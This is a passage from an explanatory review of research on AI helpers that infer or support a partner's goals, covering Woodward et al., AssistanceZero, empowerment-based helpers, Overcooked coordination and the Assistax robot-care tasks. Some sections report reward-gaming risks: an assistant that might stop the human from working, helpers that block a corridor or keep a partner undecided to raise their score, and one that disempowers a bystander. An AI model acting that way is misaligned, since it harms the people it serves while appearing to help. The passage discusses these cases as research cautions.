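Most of the helpers described so far chose between a handful of goals, such as two block shapes or six recipes, and many worked only with the partner they had trained with. Helping people at home or at work would require handling goals and partners not seen in training. These are separate problems, because a helper might recognise many goals from one partner's habits but misread everyone else, or work well with strangers but only when they have one of two familiar goals.

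### Learning to watch, follow and ask

*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) trained an assistant with a simulated partner and then had it help people. In most of the experiments, the assistant and a principal share a five-by-five grid containing ten objects of two kinds. They have ten steps to collect objects by walking onto them. Each object of the right kind earns both players 1 point, and each object of the wrong kind loses them both 1 point. Only the principal knows which kind is right, and the players can only move or stand still.

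The two agents train together on many such tasks. The assistant's network has a memory that starts each episode blank, and training changes the network only between episodes. During an episode, the assistant can therefore learn the goal only from what it sees the principal do.

The researchers tested the trained pairs on new arrangements of objects. In one version the principal could move without penalty, and in another each of its moves lost the team 0.4 points.

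| Team | Score with free movement | Score when the principal's moves cost 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| With an assistant that has no memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| With the trained assistant | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| With an assistant that can see the goal | 4.9 | 4.0 |

The trained assistant provided about two thirds of the benefit of a fully informed one when moving carried no penalty, and 86 per cent when it did. With the penalty, the assistant earned nearly all the points, and it could sometimes infer the goal from the principal standing still. When there are only two kinds of object, the principal can signal which one it wants by either moving or staying still, but only a partner that has learned this code can use it.

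Two more experiments made information harder to get. In one, each player could see only the cells next to it, and all the objects lay around the edge of the grid. The assistant learned to walk with the principal until a move revealed the goal, then went off to collect objects by itself.

The other experiment used a small L-shaped space with a single object, and each of the principal's moves carried a penalty of 0.1. In half of the tasks the assistant could see the goal for itself, so volunteering the information every time would have wasted the principal's moves. The assistant learned to step into the principal's view when it didn't know the goal. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it. Woodward and colleagues describe this as a question and an answer. The assistant earned 0.5 points on average, which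 is the maximum if the object is worth collecting half the time. But there were only eight possible tasks and the agents had trained on all of them, so we don't know whether they would ask questions in a new setting.

In the final experiment, ten people played the principal in a fruit-picking version of the game. They averaged 3.8 points alone and 4.2 with the assistant, a statistically significant gain, though the assistant and its original partner averaged 4.6. In 12 per cent of games with people, the assistant went for the wrong fruit throughout. Without those games the average was 4.7, as good as the original pair's. The assistant could therefore work well with people, but it sometimes misread what they wanted.

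The averages imply that a team earned only about half a point when the assistant was wrong about the fruit. Compared with playing alone, people gained about 0.9 points when the assistant read them correctly and lost about 3.3 when it didn't. By these figures, which are rough because of rounding, people would have done better alone if the assistant had misread them in more than about one game in five.

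### More possible houses than anyone could list

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of possible goals from two to more than 10^400. In its Minecraft Building Assistance Game, a human and an assistant build a house in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Only the human can see the plan. Both players can move, place blocks and break them, which gives more than 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to the building and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

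If all 10^400 goals were equally likely, it would take about 1,330 bits to identify one. A single choice among 20,000 actions conveys at most about 14 bits, so the human would have to act more than 90 times before the assistant could be sure of the plan. Houses are much more predictable than equally likely goals would be, because if one wall is three blocks high, the opposite wall probably is too. The houses in the game come from an earlier project in which people built whatever they liked, and Laidlaw and colleagues kept some back for testing.

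The assistant can do some jobs without knowing much about the plan, such as digging out a foundation once the human has marked its outline. Decorations require much more specific knowledge. If the assistant thinks a block has probability p of being right, placing it earns an average reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Ignoring later effects, it should place the block only if p is above one half.

This makes it hard to learn by trial and error. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that adjusts an agent's policy directly from the rewards it receives. An untrained assistant usually places the wrong blocks, so the assistant soon learned to build almost nothing. The shared reward also depends on what the human does, which hides the effect of the assistant's own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because the assistant had to learn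 to guess the goal and to act on its guess at the same time, from a very noisy signal.

### Separating the guess from the plan

AssistanceZero splits these two jobs. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search, which plans by simulating many sequences of moves. AlphaZero can work out what each chess move leads to because it is given the rules, but a building assistant isn't told what the human will do next or which blocks will earn points.

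AssistanceZero's network therefore makes four predictions from everything it has seen in the game so far: which actions look promising for the assistant, how much reward is still to come, what the human will do next, and which type of block belongs in each cell. The search then uses these predictions:

1. It picks an action for the assistant, favouring those that have done well in earlier simulations, those the network recommends and those it has rarely tried.
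2. It draws an action for the human from the network's predictions and works out the resulting state of the building.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, where it uses the network's estimate of the reward still to come.
5. It updates the average result for each action along the way and starts again from the present.

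After many simulations, the assistant favours the actions that the search chose most often. Step 3 can be written as

estimated reward = Σ R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) × P(θ | history)

where θ is a possible house and the history includes the simulated actions. If the network gives wood a probability of 0.7 in some cell, for example, a wooden block there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

The human knows the plan, so the blocks she places are evidence about it, but the assistant's own blocks aren't. AssistanceZero therefore scores a simulated human block using its belief about the plan after updating on that block, and scores an assistant block using its belief before the block is placed.

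After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to bring its recommendations closer to the search's choices and its predictions closer to what happened. The network learns to predict houses by comparing its guesses with the true plans, which are available only during training.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the methods over 1,000 games, using houses that the assistants hadn't seen and a simulated human that imitated recorded players.

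| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best version of PPO was trained with extra encouragement to place correct blocks and was rewarded only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward scheme could be dangerous, because an assistant that isn't rewarded for the human's work might learn to stop her from doing it.

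AssistanceZero did equally well when the researchers turned off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly. Its advantage over PPO therefore came from what it had learned by searching during training, not from extra computation during the test. Memory was essential, as it was for Woodward and colleagues' assistant. In a smaller test, the assistant contributed nothing without memory.

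### Which simulated human should a helper practise with?

The assistant trains with a fixed model of a human, which can respond to changes in the building but doesn't learn to teach the assistant. In this respect, the training problem is closer to Fern and colleagues' version of assistance, which treats the person as part of the environment, than to the two-player game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solved.

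Laidlaw and colleagues built eight models of human behaviour in three ways. Some learned only to earn reward. Others learned to imitate five people from recordings of 18 building sessions. The rest used piKL, a method that plans for reward but stays close to the imitated behaviour.

The researchers measured how well each model predicted real players' actions using cross-entropy, which is lower for better predictions. They also compared how fast the models and real people built houses alone.

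| Human model | Prediction score (lower is better) | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward only, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-seeking models were too efficient to resemble people. The imitation model predicted single actions best, but its small errors built up and it fell behind. The piKL model predicted people's actions nearly as well and worked at about their speed. The researchers trained an assistant with each model, then paired each assistant with all the other models. Assistants trained with reward-seeking models did worst, and those trained with piKL models were generally the best.

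They then compared AssistanceZero with two imitation-based assistants, again with a simulated human. One learned to predict builders' actions without seeing the plan and acted only when it was confident, somewhat like autocomplete. The other started from the same network and then learned to imitate a skilled human assistant. The simulated human needed 245 building actions alone, 240 with the first assistant, 241 with the second and 179 with AssistanceZero. With each assistant, about the same share of the house was completed as when the simulated human worked alone, or slightly more.

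The difference is large, but the second assistant learned from recordings of just nine assisted sessions. The comparison shows that AssistanceZero makes much better use of a small amount of human data combined with a lot of simulation. It doesn't test imitation with thousands of expert sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for refining chatbots, because a single step to the left or a single block is hard to judge out of context.

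### Sixteen people build a house five times

In the most important test, 16 people each built one house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the assistant that imitated an expert, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. None of the assistants could see the plan. The order of the conditions varied, so practice should not have favoured any of them, and participants were not told which assistant they were working with.

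Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human assistant. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided test, 5 per cent level). Laidlaw and colleagues show the size of that reduction only in a chart, and the human assistant was a single player.

Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. An assistant that has learned how houses look can infer the intended height of the whole wall from a single broken block. Woodward and colleagues' assistant often could not recover from a wrong guess because its games lasted only ten steps, whereas the longer building task gave people time to correct the assistant.

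### Helping without guessing the goal

Another approach is to give the partner more options and let it choose. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers to increase the number of situations that another agent, the leader, could reach. They reasoned that most goals are easier to achieve with more options, so a helper can be useful without knowing the leader's goal.

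They measured the leader's choice in three ways. The simplest counts the states it might reach in the next n steps. The second, entropic choice, also takes account of how likely each state is:

choice = −Σ P(s′ | s) × log P(s′ | s)

Here s is the current state, and the sum is over the states s′ that the leader might be in n steps later. With logarithms to base 2, a leader that is equally likely to end up in any of eight places has 3 bits of choice. If a closed door limits it to two equally likely places, it has 1 bit. The third measure, immediate choice, depends only on how varied the leader's next action is likely to be, so it is much quicker to calculate.

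In a small grid world, the leader wanted an apple behind a door that only the helper could open, by standing on a switch. Helpers learned to hold the door open if they looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. More short-sighted helpers didn't, so the leader never reached the apple.

In a harder game, two players had to stand on different sides of an apple to pick it. The leader had already learned to play with a cooperative partner. With a random partner, it had 19 per cent of the maximum immediate choice and earned 4 per cent of the possible reward. With a cooperative partner, it had 55 per cent of the choice and earned 94 per cent of the reward. A new helper that tried only to increase the leader's choice eventually did about as well as one that earned reward for the apples.

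In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from its pursuers. They did better than helpers that shared the leader's reward, perhaps because the measure of choice changed at every step, while captures were rare.

All the leaders were simulated, and in the apple and tag games the helpers' training used the probabilities from which the leader's network calculated its choice. A helper for people would have to estimate these probabilities from behaviour because it couldn't read them directly.

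*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a related measure, empowerment, which depends on how much a person's actions affect what happens later:

I(a; s⁺ | s) = average of log [P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)]

Here a is the human's action, s is the current state and s⁺ is a future state. If the human is equally likely to press any of four buttons, her empowerment is 2 bits when each button opens a different door and zero when all four open the same door. The helper tries to maximise her total empowerment over time, with later steps counting for less.

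Empowerment and entropic choice are the same when chance plays no part, but they can differ when it does. For example, a boat adrift in a storm could end up in many places, so its captain has a lot of entropic choice but very little empowerment, because steering makes no difference.

The 2024 method calculates empowerment from the actions the human tends to take instead of every action open to her. It learns this from experience, which makes it practical in larger environments. It outperformed earlier methods on simple simulated tasks and worked in Overcooked. The paper's "human" is another policy that trains alongside the helper, so these results aren't evidence of how people would respond.

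### When more options are the wrong kind of help

A helper that tries to keep its partner's options open can block the one thing the partner wants. In another of Franzmeyer and colleagues' grid worlds, the leader's apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, and the leader could reach it without help. A helper that looked only a short way ahead but gave weight to later steps stood at the entrance and kept the leader out, because the leader would have had so few choices inside. Helpers that looked further ahead moved out of the way. The researchers could tell which setting worked because they knew where the apple was, but a designer who doesn't know the partner's goals couldn't check this.

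A person who knows what she wants can also look as though she has little choice. Suppose a leader next to an apple steps towards it 97 per cent of the time and in each of three other directions 1 per cent of the time. Its immediate choice is 0.24 bits, compared with 2 bits for a leader that is undecided between four directions. A helper that maximises this measure can score higher by keeping its partner undecided.

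The 2024 paper proves that empowerment guarantees a certain level of average reward if the helper looks far enough ahead. But the proof assumes that the human's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Suppose a helper can unlock one of two doors, with a kitchen behind the first and four storerooms behind the second. If the human is equally likely to want any of the five rooms, unlocking the second door gives her what she wants 80 per cent of the time. If she wants the kitchen nine times out of ten, unlocking the second door gives her what she wants only 10 per cent of the time. Using her actual behaviour helps correct for this, but a helper may learn little about how much she values a room she has never been able to enter.

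Giving a partner options helps most when she can finish the job herself. An assistant in the building game could clear the ground without knowing the plan, but to build a wall it has to choose a place and a height. The parent in Daycare can't leave the choice to the child either, because it can't tell the fruits apart and so can't put one of each in front of the child.

Giving one person more options can also leave another with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) analyses an assistant that serves a user while a bystander shares the same space. It defines a local tradeoff action as one that raises the user's present and future empowerment, relative to a reference assistant, while lowering the bystander's. Some actions benefit both people or harm neither, so the overall effect depends on how often the assistant chooses the harmful ones. Bottlenecks that the assistant controls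 are a special case. For example, the assistant can raise its score by keeping the bystander out of a narrow passage so that the user can get through, and the score does not include the harm to the bystander.

### Why separately trained partners clash

When two agents train together, each adapts to the other's habits. If several habits work equally well, the agents adopt one by chance, and their reward gives them no reason to prefer one that strangers would share. In Woodward and colleagues' experiment with restricted vision, each pair learned to start by moving in a particular direction, which varied between training runs. If all four directions were equally likely, two players from different runs would share the same habit one time in four. With three independent habits like this, they would agree on all three one time in 64.

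This is less of a problem for habits that follow from the task itself. Nearly everyone who builds a house starts at the bottom, so an assistant that expects this will usually be right. But when a player learns to stand still to mean "lemons", nothing in the task would lead a person taking over that role to do the same, and they could easily do the opposite.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues studied the problem in the cooking game Overcooked. In one of their kitchens, Asymmetric Advantages, two cooks work in separate areas where different jobs are quick to do, so a good team divides the work by position. Across the kitchens, agents trained with copies of themselves did much worse with human-like partners than with those copies. Agents trained with a model learned from human play generally did better with people.

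Agapiou and colleagues' trained agents scored close to random in Melting Pot's cooking tests, which pair agents with unfamiliar cooks. The low scores could mean that the agents had learned incompatible habits or that they had never learned to cook properly. We would need their scores with their own partners to tell which.

Real people are also unfamiliar partners, and Woodward and colleagues' and Laidlaw and colleagues' helpers were useful to them despite having trained only with simulated partners. Woodward and colleagues' helper trained without any human data, while Laidlaw and colleagues' trained with a model based on recordings of five people. But the studies had 26 participants between them, the tasks were very different, and neither study gave people both a helper trained with human data and one trained without it, so we can't tell from them how much the recordings improved the help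 that real people received.

### A robot carer meets new patients

Simulation lets researchers test a helper with many more partners. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) has five tasks in which a robot arm helps a simulated person: scratching an itch, brushing teeth, feeding, washing an arm and repositioning a weak arm. The person can move an arm or their head to make the robot's job easier, and may have a tremor, weak joints or a limited range of movement. The robot and the person receive the same reward.

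Each simulated person can also have preferences about how hard the robot presses, how fast it moves and how often it breaks and renews contact. These preferences account for 40 to 50 per cent of the maximum reward. For speed and force, the robot earns the full amount within a preferred range and less outside it:

reward outside the range = exp(−(x − c)² / 2w²)

Here x is the robot's speed or force, c is the middle of the preferred range and w is half its width. The default range for speed is 0.06 to 0.14 metres per second. A robot moving at 0.10 gets the full reward, one moving just above 0.14 gets about 61 per cent, and one moving at 0.20 gets about 4 per cent.

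For each task, the researchers trained a population of simulated people, each with its own robot, and then swapped their partners. This cross-play test used 32 robots and 32 people per task, which gives 992 pairs that had not trained together as well as the 32 original pairs. Some partners had learned incompatible strategies. In one case, a robot and a simulated person did well only with each other.

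In a separate test, Hinckeldey and colleagues trained a robot with just five simulated people and measured how well it adapted to 625 others. They deliberately made the test hard by choosing the five who cared most about speed. The robot did significantly worse with the new people, almost entirely because it earned less reward for meeting their preferences. It could still do the basic tasks, but not in the way the new people wanted.

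The choice of training partners helps explain this. The total reward for preferences is fixed, so the more a person cares about speed, the less the robot gets for satisfying their other preferences. Suppose speed makes up 80 per cent of that reward for the training partners. A robot that satisfies them on speed alone gets 80 per cent of the reward and has little more to gain from learning about force or contact. With a new person for whom speed makes up only 10 per cent, the same behaviour gets 10 per cent.

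The robot and the simulated person both receive a list of the preferred ranges and their importance, so the robot doesn't have to infer these preferences from behaviour. It still fails to act well on preferences unlike those it trained with. A robot that also had to discover the preferences would face a harder problem, closer to the one the parent faces in Daycare.

The robot in this test also had no memory, so it couldn't learn about its partner during an episode. Memory hadn't improved results when robots and people trained together, but those robots didn't have to adapt to unfamiliar partners. In Woodward and colleagues' first experiment and in the building game, where the helper had to work out a hidden goal, memory accounted for most of the difference between helping and not helping.

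The gap shrank considerably when the researchers trained the robot with more simulated people, or chose the training and test partners at random from the same population. A more varied set of partners helps, at least when new partners resemble the old ones. The simulated people all learned by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and differed mainly in their preferences, their disabilities and the habits they picked up in training. Real patients would differ in many more ways, and could change their minds partway through a task.
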